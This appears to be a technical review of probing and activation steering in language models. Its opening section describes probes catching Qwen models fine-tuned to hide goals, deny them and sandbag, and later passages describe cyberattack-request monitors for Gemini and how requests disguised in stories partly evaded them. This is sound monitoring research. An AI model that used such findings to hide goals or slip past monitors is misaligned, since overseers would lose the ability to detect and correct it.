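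Probes can work without evidence in the text if their training data are broad enough. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 conversations to detect statements that the model has reason to believe are false. They then tested eight versions of a Qwen model, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They measured how well a probe separated these false denials from honest denials of goals the model did not have. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. It was lowest, at 0.63, for a model trained to sandbag in mathematics, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the sandbagging. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the goal until it sees the example.

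These results come from a probe that is itself a small transformer and reads many tokens and layers at once, so they don't show that a linear probe could do the same. Asking the model whether it had told the truth worked about as well. The relative probability it assigned to admitting or denying a lie gave a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

A separate test used the probes to detect sabotage by AI agents. On most of the larger models, linear, MLP and more complex probes scored within 0.05 of each other. On Kimi K3, the probes that read a single token scored 0.89 (linear) and 0.94 (MLP), while two probes that read many tokens scored 0.98.

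### Long prompts and the probes for Gemini

A probe gives each token a score, but a monitor needs one score for the whole prompt. With s_j for the score of token j and n for the number of tokens, common ways to combine them are

mean = (s₁ + … + s_n) / n

maximum = the largest s_j

attention = a₁s₁ + … + a_n s_n

The attention weights a_j are positive and add up to 1. The probe computes them from the activations, so it can learn which tokens matter. An attention probe often has several heads, each with its own weights and scores, and adds up their results.

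How a monitor combines a probe's token scores matters little for a short prompt but a great deal for a long one. Suppose a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains a 100-token request for a cyberattack. If each token of the request scores +10 and every other token scores −1, the mean is −0.999, compared with −1 without the request. The maximum is +10. However, with the maximum, a single high-scoring harmless token can trigger a false alarm, and a long prompt has more tokens that might do so. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, about 59% of harmless prompts of this length will trigger a false alarm. Attention weighting can miss the request, as the mean does. Even if each token of the request gets a thousand times the weight of any other token, the request receives only 10% of the total weight.

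In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran into this problem when they built probes to detect requests for cyberattacks. Except where noted, they trained the probes only on short prompts and then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens.

| Probe | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
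|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum for each head | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, then maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The two linear probes were trained identically and differed only in how they combined the scores, yet one missed 99.1% of the attacks in long prompts and the other missed 1.7%. The attention probe, which first passes every activation through a small MLP, still missed 87.9%. Training it on long prompts solved the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. Taking the maximum over short windows worked almost as well without long training prompts. Kramár and colleagues also report that their probes that take a maximum for each head handled long prompts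 better than MLP probes that average over tokens.

The linear probes may have underperformed on short prompts because the researchers tuned the training settings for larger probes. On 12 public datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for a standard logistic regression from earlier work. The attention probe reached 0.975 on the same datasets, so it can be the better choice when the new data resemble the training data.

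The best way for a probe to combine tokens depends on the dataset. In EleutherAI's tests, averaging over tokens was better than using only the last token on one collection of datasets and worse on another. Attention probes with eight heads mostly beat averaging on the first collection. On the second, they were not clearly better than last-token probes, even though they can put all their weight on the last token.

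Better aggregation helped much less with disguised attacks. When Gemini 2.5 Pro hid the requests inside stories, the windowed attention probe missed 42.5% of them and the averaged linear probe missed 47.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 20.7%. Running a language model on every prompt costs over 10,000 times as much as running a probe, so Kramár and colleagues tested a combination that uses the probe's result when it is clear and sends uncertain cases to the language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide.

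### Which failures a nonlinear probe repairs

Comparisons between deployed probes often change several things at once, so an improvement can be wrongly attributed to a probe's nonlinearity. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested probes for malicious prompts on Llama-3.1-8B. A linear probe on the last token detected 97.4% of malicious prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Adding an average of 3.3 typos per message, mostly near the end, lowered detection by 12.0 percentage points. The drop was only 0.3 points for an MLP probe averaged over all tokens and 0.9 points for a linear probe averaged over the last 16, so most of the improvement came from reading more tokens. When every second word had a typo, detection fell by 16.8 points for the MLP probe and 6.9 points for the last-token linear probe.

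Probe performance fell more on new datasets than on text with typing errors. David and colleagues left each of their 29 datasets out of training in turn and tested the probes on it. AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92 across five probe designs, including linear, MLP and attention probes.

Bhandari and colleagues provide the best evidence that nonlinear probes can outperform linear ones on new data. For three models, they trained probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on two others, HaluEval and PopQA. The MLP probe had the highest AUROC in five of the six tests, beating the best linear method by 0.007 to 0.095. In the sixth, Qwen on PopQA, the MLP probe scored 0.573 and the mean difference scored 0.672, even though the mean difference had barely beaten chance on the original questions. Part of the MLP probe's advantage may again come from the exclusive-or built into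 the labels.

The same labels also keep probes from relying on cues such as answer length, which may help on new data. To test this, Bhandari and colleagues compared their MLP probes with MLP probes trained on ordinary correct/incorrect labels. The new labels raised AUROC by an average of 0.052 across the six tests on new data. With the new labels, switching from the linear probe that scored highest on the original questions to an MLP probe raised AUROC by 0.041. The MLP probes trained on different labels also read different tokens, so some of the 0.052 may come from that difference. Still, removing a misleading cue from the training data seems to have mattered at least as much as making the probe nonlinear.

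Nonlinear probes, like linear ones, can need a new alarm threshold when conditions change. In the medical study, the best threshold for Llama-3-8B's linear probe was 0.64 on textbook questions, 0.97 on patients' questions and 0.04 on slang, so a fixed threshold would fail even where the probe still ranked examples well. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tested unchanged probes after updates to the underlying model. By its criterion, the old threshold failed in eight of nine cases for linear probes and seven of nine for MLP probes, although the MLP probes' AUROC changed by less than 0.01. Resetting the threshold brought the false-alarm rate to between half and twice its target in all nine cases for both kinds of probe.

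MLP probes can be harder to move to a different model than linear probes. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), MLP probes for harmful content scored below linear ones even on the model they were trained on. They did badly on other models until the researchers rescaled the inputs to suit the new model, and they still detected less of the harmful content than the linear probe at low false-alarm rates.

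An MLP probe can succeed where a linear probe fails because the classes need a nonlinear boundary, as when the probe has to combine two features that the model stores separately. If the training set is misleading, a probe that uses the wrong cue fits the training labels as well as one that uses the concept, so switching to an MLP cannot fix the problem and may even give the probe more wrong cues to use.

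## Steering with a single mean-difference direction

Steering can test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. If adding the mean difference v, scaled by a strength α, changes the model's behaviour on new prompts as intended, then the later layers respond to the direction. If it doesn't, the model may still use the concept in a form that a fixed vector cannot change.

### Controls

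Adding any large enough vector changes a model's output, so the most basic control is a random vector of the same length. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, steered a small Qwen model from English towards Chinese at layer 18. With the language direction, 99.4% of the output characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector. Steering from Chinese towards English cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while a random vector lowered it only to 86.6%.

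Random vectors are a weak control because activations vary mainly along a few directions, and a random vector in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to all of them. A mean difference computed for an unrelated concept, or from shuffled labels, is a stronger control.

The test prompts should be new, and preferably in a different format from the training prompts, because a vector may capture the format. The researcher also needs to measure coherence. At high strength, Srivastav's steering produced Chinese in all 200 responses to a set of school science questions, but none contained a valid answer. Counting only Chinese characters would have made this look like a complete success. When steering fails, the researcher can check for a programming error by running the same code with a direction known to work, such as one for refusing requests.

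### Why some behaviours are hard to steer

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 behaviours, each with its own set of multiple-choice questions. The set for short-sightedness, for example, includes a question about whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each of 250 training questions, Braun ran the model twice, once with each answer filled in, and recorded the activation at the answer token in layer 13 of 32. The difference between the two activations is Δ_i, and the steering vector s is the average of Δ_i over the training questions.

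Braun then steered the model on 500 other questions and measured the change in

logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(the other answer)

The vector made the intended answer more likely on average, but less likely on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

Braun compared seven kinds of training prompt, which combined filled-in answers, instructions and worked examples in different ways, but none solved the problem. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a shorter paper on the same experiments, reports that vectors from different prompt types for the same behaviour had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86, yet worked about equally well. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt were usually hard to steer with the others. The vectors' effects on individual questions agreed much less,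 and were negatively correlated for some pairs of prompt types. How hard a behaviour is to steer therefore seems to depend mostly on the behaviour and its dataset, but which questions go wrong also depends on the vector.

Two properties of the training activations predicted how well a behaviour could be steered. The first is how closely the differences for single questions agree with the steering vector:

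agreement = average over i of cos(Δ_i, s)

The second is how well the two classes separate along the line through their averages. If m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two classes on this line, and σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances of the positions, the discriminability index is

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

In the earlier example with two correlated entries, d′ along the mean difference is 1. Agreement and d′ can give different predictions, because only agreement depends on which activations belong to the same question. If activations vary widely between questions but changing the answer always shifts the activation in the same way, agreement is perfect and d′ is low.

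Across the 36 datasets, both predictors had statistically significant rank correlations with the average steering effect and with the share of questions that moved the wrong way. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured similar correlations in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Instead of d′, they used a signal-to-noise ratio that counts the variance in every direction, not just along the line:

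SNR = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (total variance of positives + total variance of negatives)

They measured steerability as the slope of a straight line fitted to the average logit difference at several steering strengths, as Braun did when ranking the datasets. Across all datasets and layers, steerability had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.82 with agreement, depending on the model, and 0.69 to 0.82 with the signal-to-noise ratio. After they removed differences between datasets, the correlations were still 0.65 and 0.74, so agreement and the signal-to-noise ratio may also help to choose a layer.

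Braun's explanation is that a low score means the model does not represent the behaviour along one direction. But vector length may account for part of the correlation. If all the differences have the same length L, then

agreement = average of (Δ_i·s) / (L‖s‖) = (s·s) / (L‖s‖) = ‖s‖ / L

When the differences agree less, they cancel more, and the steering vector is shorter. Braun found that single differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. Both studies multiplied the unscaled vector by the same strengths for every dataset, so behaviours with low agreement were generally steered less strongly and would show a smaller average effect even if their directions were equally good.

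Vector length cannot be the whole explanation. Bhattarai and Alhanai found that the signal-to-noise ratio predicted steerability on the personality datasets better than the vector's squared length did in five of the six models. Lengthening a vector also makes a small effect larger without changing its sign, so length doesn't explain why more questions move the wrong way when agreement is low. This correlation is the better evidence that agreement measures the quality of the direction.

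The multiple-choice format may also lower agreement. The answer that shows the behaviour is A in some questions and B in others, so each difference includes the change of letter as well as the change in behaviour. The letter component has opposite signs in the two cases, so it mostly cancels in the average but makes the individual differences point in different directions. A low agreement score can therefore result from a behaviour signal that is weak relative to the letter signal, even if the model doesn't represent the behaviour along a curve.

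Bhattarai and Alhanai tested what the separation measures track by creating artificial activations in which the concept had a known direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the mean difference matched that direction. In this test, a poor match came from estimating the average from 400 noisy pairs. This kind of noise doesn't seem to affect Braun's vectors much. For most datasets, a vector computed from 150 examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500. If those vectors point the wrong way, more examples of the same kind are unlikely to help.

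Braun also reports that trained linear classifiers separated the two classes almost completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This does not show that those behaviours are linearly readable, because Braun fitted the classifiers and measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can separate that many examples whatever their labels are.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no correlation between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B (r = −0.045), which seems to contradict the other two studies. But they measured separation as the raw gap between positive and negative examples, whereas d′ and the signal-to-noise ratio divide the gap by the variation within each group. They also defined success as the final score for the behaviour instead of the change from the unsteered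 model, so a behaviour the model already showed could score highly even if the vector had no effect. Their result is a good reason not to rely on the raw gap, but it does not test Braun's predictors.

### Medical errors that steering did not correct

A direction that predicts a failure may still be useless for correcting it. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer 10,178 medical exam questions ten times each and sorted the wrong answers into three types: missing knowledge, faulty reasoning from correct facts, and "overthinking", where the model answered the same question correctly in at least six of the ten attempts.

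The type of failure was only weakly readable from the last token's activation. A linear classifier identified the type with 51.5% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The classifier distinguished overthinking from the other two types with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing "not overthinking".

Liu also computed mean differences between correct answers and each type of failure, and compared them with the weights of trained probes. The probe weights classified failures with 51.2% accuracy and the mean differences with 51.5%, but the cosines between the two sets of directions were only 0.23 to 0.54. Classification accuracy is therefore not enough to choose which direction to add. Liu gives the same 51.5% for a logistic regression on the 50 main components of the activations, so the figure may not measure the mean differences alone.

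Neither worked. Liu tested 29 ways of adding fixed vectors, including mean differences, probe weights, combinations of up to five directions, and vectors added at several layers at once. The table shows some of the results on 1,273 new questions, along with results from trying to remove a direction and from training a small neural network to adjust the activations.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
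|---|---|
| Add the vector for the detected type of failure | −0.2 |
| The same at five layers | −1.6 |
| Add the direction shared by all three types | −12.1 |
| Remove the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Remove a random direction (average of ten) | +0.3 |
| Adjust activations with a trained neural network | +2.8 |

The vectors changed 38% to 56% of the answers in the three conditions that Liu examined in detail, but the changes did not favour the right answer. The same code also worked with a refusal direction. The result rules out large improvements better than small ones, since the 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points. Liu argues that so many results near zero would be astronomically unlikely if the true effect were 2.5 points or more, but this assumes that the tests were independent, and they used the same model and questions. The neural network's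 gain (p = 0.025) is weak evidence because it was a single success among dozens of tests.

Liu attributes the failure to overlap between the failure directions and the computation that produces correct answers. On average, 88% of each vector lay along a direction shared by all three types. A simpler reason to expect a fixed vector to fail is that the right answer is A for one question and C for another, and the same vector cannot encode both. It could only help by improving the model's general reasoning.

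The vectors may also capture the result of a failure instead of its cause, because Liu computed most of them from completed answers. At the end of the prompt, before the model had started to answer, a probe for overthinking was right only 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so there may have been little to correct at that point. Probing still helped identify which answers to trust. When Liu kept only the 60% of answers that a correctness probe rated highest, accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%.

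### Switching the output language

Srivastav's language directions worked much better, although they are not mean differences. For each pair of languages, Srivastav collected activations for 10,000 to 20,000 translated sentence pairs, found the 150 directions along which the activations varied most, and kept the one that best separated the two languages. Srivastav tested seven Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Granite models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In all four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, some combination of layer and strength switched the output completely from English to Chinese, and another did the reverse.

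The best layer varied with the model, the language pair and the direction of the switch. Steering towards English was easier than steering away from it in all eight comparisons that involved English. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering switched 82.5% of outputs to English without heavy repetition, but only 6.6% to Chinese. A direction can thus steer well with one sign and poorly with the other, and a probe's accuracy would not show this difference.

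Srivastav also compared the language axis with the mean difference in the smallest Qwen model, using pushes of the same size. From English to Chinese, the axis succeeded in 24.5% of cases and the mean difference in 11.2%. From Chinese to English, the rates were 47.5% and 25.2%. These results are consistent with Belrose's argument for the mean difference, which concerns the worst case and does not imply the largest effect. One model and one language pair are too few to show which method is better in general.

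Language may be easier to steer than medical accuracy because every prompt needs the same change. The same push towards Chinese suits questions about cooking and history, whereas each medical question has its own right answer. The two studies also differ in how well the activations separate the classes, and by Braun's predictors, language should be easier to steer for that reason alone. Comparing the studies therefore can't show which difference matters more.

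On the science questions, moderate steering made the small Qwen model reason in Chinese 98.0% of the time, but its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 80.5%. Most of the loss came from badly formatted answers, and the model got 92.5% of the validly formatted ones right. Asking for Chinese in the prompt instead gave 85.5% accuracy, but only 70.5% of the responses contained Chinese reasoning.

Srivastav also tested whether the model needs the direction by removing the language component instead of adding to it. In the small Qwen model, removing it at early and middle layers barely changed the share of Chinese characters, but removing it at the last layer reduced the share from 89.0% to 17.6%. Adding the direction worked at many layers where removing it did almost nothing, probably because the model also represents the language in other ways.

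### How steering strength changes the output

Steering has no visible effect when its strength is too low and ruins the output when it is too high. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives what a mean-difference vector should do at each strength in a simplified model. In this model, each concept is a set of tokens, each context contains tokens from only one concept, and a token is more likely after a context from its own concept. The activation feeds directly into the unembedding, and the model has learned the token probabilities in its training data exactly.

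For each token z, define M(z) as its average log-probability in contexts with the target concept minus its average log-probability in contexts without it. A logit equals a log-probability plus a constant that is the same for all tokens in that context. Adding αv therefore raises each token's logit by αM(z), again up to a shared constant, and the new probabilities are

p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / (the sum of the same product over all tokens)

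For example, suppose the next word after "The film was" can only be "superb" (M = 2), "good" (M = 1) or "dull" (M = 0), and we steer towards praise.

| Strength α | "superb" | "good" | "dull" | "superb" or "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 37% | 27% | 35% | 65% |
| 2 | 71% | 19% | 9% | 91% |
| 4 | 96% | 4% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

"Good" becomes more likely at first and then less likely, even though it fits the target concept. The reason is that

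rate of change of log p_α(z) = M(z) − (average of M under p_α)

A token gains probability as long as its M is above the current average. As α grows, the average rises past the M of one token after another, until only the tokens with the highest M still gain. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of every token except those with the highest or lowest M has a single peak, and that tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than tokens within it. There may therefore be a range of α in which the concept is prominent but several words are still likely.

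The total probability of the target concept always rises with α and follows an S-shaped curve, as in the last column of the table. The model's loss on its training data also rises. For small α,

increase in loss ≈ ½ · (variance of M) · α²

where the variance is an average over contexts. There is no term proportional to α, because the trained model already has the lowest possible loss. Halving a small α therefore cuts the damage to about a quarter while cutting the intended effect only to about half.

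A fourth result applies to transformers with normalisation. Every layer normalises its input, so what the later layers add stays bounded while αv keeps growing. The final normalisation then removes the length of the sum, and the logits approach

Norm[v] · W_U

At very high steering strengths, the model gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the prompt. These are the probabilities the logit lens gives when applied to v. This doesn't establish whether the logit lens can predict a vector's effect at ordinary strengths.

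Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts, such as joy, evil and mathematics. Many tokens showed the predicted peak. On a million tokens of web text, the loss rose on both sides of α = 0 and levelled off at large strengths. The share of responses that expressed the concept, as judged by another language model, mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In some of the exceptions, punctuation became the most likely next token and the text broke down.

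Bas and Novak found a different curve when they tried strengths from 1 to 20 on their 50 behaviours. Expression of the behaviour usually rose to a peak at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while coherence and relevance to the question fell steadily from the start. This is compatible with the theory, which describes the probability of the next token, whereas Bas and Novak used GPT-4.1 to score whole responses. For example, a model that repeats "evil" a hundred times assigns a high probability to evil words but does not convincingly play an evil character.

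The steered responses averaged 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 when Bas and Novak prompted models to show the behaviour instead. For relevance, the steered responses scored 44.0 and the prompted ones 78.6 or 82.4, depending on the model. Steering was slightly better than prompting the same model at producing personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and much worse at imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a tendency but cannot supply facts about a person's life. Their ranking of behaviours is uncertain, because stock characters such as pirates reached higher peaks than personality traits in their experiment on steering strength but scored lower in the comparison with prompting.

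The best strength can also depend on how the model is used. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) steered six models to refuse more or less, both in ordinary chat and as agents that use tools over several turns. If the effect were proportional to α in each setting, the ratio of the effect in agents to the effect in chat would be the same at every strength. The ratio changed in four of the five cases where Pinto could test this. For Llama-3.1-8B it ranged from 0.067 to 1.108, and for one direction in Qwen2.5-7B from 10.05 to 0.835. A researcher who tested only one strength could therefore conclude that steering is weaker in agents or that it is stronger, depending on the strength.

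The ratio changes because both responses are roughly S-shaped, with similar plateaus but different midpoints. Llama reached half the full effect at a strength of 4.8 in chat and 5.9 as an agent. Qwen2.5-7B reached it at 33.0 in chat and 20.6 as an agent. A strength chosen in chat can therefore be too low for Llama as an agent and too high for Qwen2.5-7B.

Curve fitting can mislead at high strengths. In one OLMo model, the effect in agents rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30 and fell to −0.005 at 43, after the text had become incoherent. The fitted midpoint was 20.4 units higher for agents than for chat, but the measured effect first reached one half at a strength 3.6 units lower in agents than in chat. Pinto excluded this case from the main results. Some of the remaining estimates also rest on little data at high strengths, because Pinto counted only coherent responses, and at one strength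 only eight pairs of responses remained.

These curves also make Braun's ranking of behaviours harder to interpret, because it relies on the slope of a straight line fitted between α = −1.5 and α = 1.5. If the response is S-shaped, the slope depends on which part of the curve this range covers, and the range covers less of the curve when the vector is short. Some behaviours that appear hard to steer may just have been steered too weakly. A researcher could test this by rescaling all the vectors to the same length and measuring both the behaviour and the coherence of the text over a much wider range of strengths.

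## Moving gradually between two points in activation space

Raising the steering strength pushes an activation further along one direction. Interpolation moves it from one known point to another and tests what the model does in between. Interpolation is a stricter test of linearity, because a mean difference can point correctly from the activation for Monday to the one for Thursday even if those for Tuesday and Wednesday lie far from the straight line between them.

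### Activations, steering vectors and probes

Researchers interpolate between activations, between steering vectors, or between probe weights. In each formula, t runs from 0 at endpoint A to 1 at endpoint B:

- Activations: h(t) = (1 − t)h_A + t·h_B
- Steering vectors: h′ = h + α[(1 − t)v_A + t·v_B]
- Probes: w(t) = (1 − t)w_A + t·w_B

The points between h_A and h_B are h(t) = h_A + t(h_B − h_A), with t between 0 and 1. If h_A and h_B are class averages, moving along this line is mean-difference steering with strength t. If a graded concept is represented linearly, so that the activation for the value x is h₀ + x·v, the midpoint between the activations for 300 and 700 is exactly the activation for 500, h₀ + 500v.

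The meaning of the midpoint between two steering vectors depends on their baselines. Suppose v_A is the average activation for cheerful text minus the average for neutral text, and v_B is the average for gloomy text minus the same neutral average. Adding their midpoint to the neutral average gives the point halfway between the cheerful and gloomy averages. But if v_A is cheerful minus gloomy and v_B is formal minus casual, the two vectors aren't ends of a single scale, and adding their midpoint applies both at half strength.

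The midpoint of two steering vectors is also usually shorter than either of them. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a midpoint of length 0.71, and two opposite ones cancel completely, so a weak effect at the midpoint may only be due to the shorter vector. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which interpolates between a model's representations of two personas, avoids this problem by rescaling each intermediate vector so that its length changes steadily from one endpoint's length to the other's.

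An interpolated probe's score is the weighted average of the two original probes' scores. The probe does not mark a point in activation space, and its score may or may not detect the intermediate value.

### Mixtures and intermediate values

The point halfway between two activations can produce a mixture of the endpoint outputs instead of an intermediate output. Suppose a model predicts numbers from a bell curve centred on 300 at one endpoint and on 700 at the other, both with a standard deviation of 100. An intermediate output would be a bell curve centred on 500 with the same standard deviation. A mixture would draw half its numbers from each original curve. Its mean would also be 500, but its standard deviation would be about 224, and numbers near 500 would be rare. Measuring only the mean can't distinguish the two.

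At the final layer, the softmax leads to a third possibility. The logits are a linear function of the normalised activation, so if we ignore the normalisation, interpolating between two activations averages their logits and gives

p_t(z) ∝ p_A(z)^(1−t) · p_B(z)^t

This favours tokens that both endpoints consider possible. With made-up probabilities for the colour of apples and bananas, averaging gives:

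| Colour | Apples | Bananas | Average of probabilities | Average of logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 79.9% | 0.1% | 40% | 11% |
| Green | 20% | 20% | 20% | 78% |
| Yellow | 0.1% | 79.9% | 40% | 11% |

In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) ran almost this experiment on Llama 3 8B, but at the input end of the model. They replaced a word's input embedding with a blend of the embeddings for "apples" and "bananas". When they asked whether the blend was red, the answer shifted smoothly from yes to no as the blend moved from apples to bananas. When they asked for its most common colour, the top answer in the middle was green, as it was in Gemma 1 and Mistral. The formula does not strictly apply, because every layer of the model comes between the embedding and the output. Still, the top answer may have been green because apples and unripe bananas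 can both be that colour. The yes-or-no question could not have revealed this middle answer, because it allows only the two endpoint answers.

### The straight midpoint on a circle

If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, a straight path between two days passes through the inside of the circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are three steps, or 154 degrees, apart, so the midpoint of the straight path between them is cos(77°) = 0.22 from the center. The midpoint along the circle is halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. The table shows how far each midpoint is from every day.

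| Distance from | Tuesday, Wednesday | Monday, Thursday | Friday, Sunday | Saturday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight midpoint | 0.81 | 0.97 | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| Midpoint along the circle | 0.45 | 1.25 | 1.80 | 2.00 |

The straight midpoint is still closer to the right days, Tuesday and Wednesday, than to the others, but only slightly. A model that computes the day from this plane would therefore score those two only slightly higher.

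Real activations are probably not confined to a plane, and a small addition can make the straight path skip the middle days. Suppose each day also has a component of its own, with length c, at right angles to the circle and to the other days' components. The straight midpoint contains half of Monday's component, half of Thursday's and none of Tuesday's, so

squared distance from Monday = 0.95 + 0.5c²

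squared distance from Tuesday = 0.65 + 1.5c²

Once c exceeds about 0.55, the midpoint is closer to Monday and Thursday than to the days between them. A model that answers with the nearest day would then jump from Monday to Thursday.

### Days, months, letters and ages in Llama

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found such jumps in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model simple addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as what day comes four days after Monday. For each prompt, they recorded the last token's activation in layer 28 of 32, late enough for the model to have worked out the answer.

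They reduced the activations to their 64 main components and averaged them by correct answer, so that all questions with the answer "Wednesday" produced one point. They then connected the points in order with a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces. For weekdays and months, the curve closed into a loop. This curve is their estimate of the activation manifold, the curve on which the model's natural activations lie. They fitted a second curve to the model's natural output probabilities, after taking square roots so that ordinary distance would be a meaningful way to compare them.

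Wurgaft and colleagues took up to 50 pairs of values in each task and moved from one value's average activation to the other's in 50 steps, once in a straight line and once along the curve. At each step, they replaced the model's own activation with the new point on 16 prompts and recorded the output. Along the curve, probability shifted steadily from each value to the next, but along the straight line it jumped between values that were not neighbours, an effect they call teleportation. Near the middle of the straight line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any day, month, letter or age.

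To measure how unnatural an output p is, they found the closest point q on the curve of natural outputs and computed

deviation = −log Σ √(p_i q_i)

This is zero when p and q are identical. The table gives the total over the 50 steps.

| Task | Straight path | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The straight path deviated 2.6 to 3.0 times as much as the curved path, but the weekday totals are small. If natural outputs put nearly all their probability on one day, an even split between Monday and Thursday has a deviation of about 0.35. The straight path's total of 0.93 therefore equals fewer than three such steps out of 50. A path that switched instantly from a natural Monday output to a natural Thursday output would score zero, so the measure also doesn't penalise skipping the days in between.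 The output plots are better evidence of teleportation than the totals.

The comparison also gives the curve an advantage. The curve passes through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so it should produce those answers on the way, whereas the straight path uses only the averages for Monday and Thursday. A path of straight segments through the same averages would show whether curvature matters, and leaving Tuesday out of the fit would show whether the curve can predict where Tuesday lies. The straight path replaced the whole activation, while the curved path replaced only the 64 main components and kept the rest of the prompt's original activation, which may explain some of the difference in deviation.

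Wurgaft and colleagues also report that distances along the two curves are almost proportional, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.999. The correlations are lower, at 0.36 to 0.89, with straight-line distances between activations. However, almost any two curves through the same ordered points would show high correlations. If neighbouring ages are about equally far apart on each curve, distance along either curve is roughly proportional to the difference in age, whatever its shape.

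A reverse experiment avoids most of these problems. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a natural sequence of outputs, such as a gradual shift from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would produce it. The search started from the straight line and did not use the fitted activation curve, yet the paths it found bent towards that curve. On a scale where 1 means lying exactly on the curve, these paths scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months and 0.78 for letters, compared with 0.42, 0.32 and 0.23 for straight lines. For ages, the scores were 0.47 and 0.24, so the search recovered that curve only partly. This is the study's strongest evidence that producing intermediate outputs requires activations off the straight line.

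The same pattern appeared for a layout that Llama could only have learned from its prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model a random walk of 2,048 words, in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. They then fitted a curved surface to the activations. Moving along this surface in one grid direction changed the model's position in that direction and left its position in the other direction nearly unchanged. Moving in a straight line made the position jump, skipping the squares in between.

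A small video model was trained to predict the motion of a car in a valley. Halfway along the straight path between the activations for two car positions, its predicted frames show the car blurred or in an ambiguous place. Along the curve, they show the car moving smoothly up the hill.

In every language task, each answer is a single token and a point on a known scale. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown the same for concepts such as refusal or sycophancy, which have no obvious list of intermediate values and affect whole responses.

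### Halfway between 300 and 700

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a scale on which mixtures and intermediate values are easy to tell apart. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution. The activations for means from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, formed a smooth curve.

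Sarfati and colleagues tried to move the mean of a model's outputs from 300 to 500 by adding half the mean difference between the activations for 700 and 300. The outputs reached a mean of 500, but their distribution was much too wide. When the researchers steered along a spline through the average activations for intermediate values, the mean rose and the width stayed close to 100. As in the weekday experiment, the spline used information about the intermediate values that the straight path did not.

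A straight path does not have to widen the output. By the formula for averaged logits, the halfway point between two exact bell curves is

√(p₃₀₀ · p₇₀₀)

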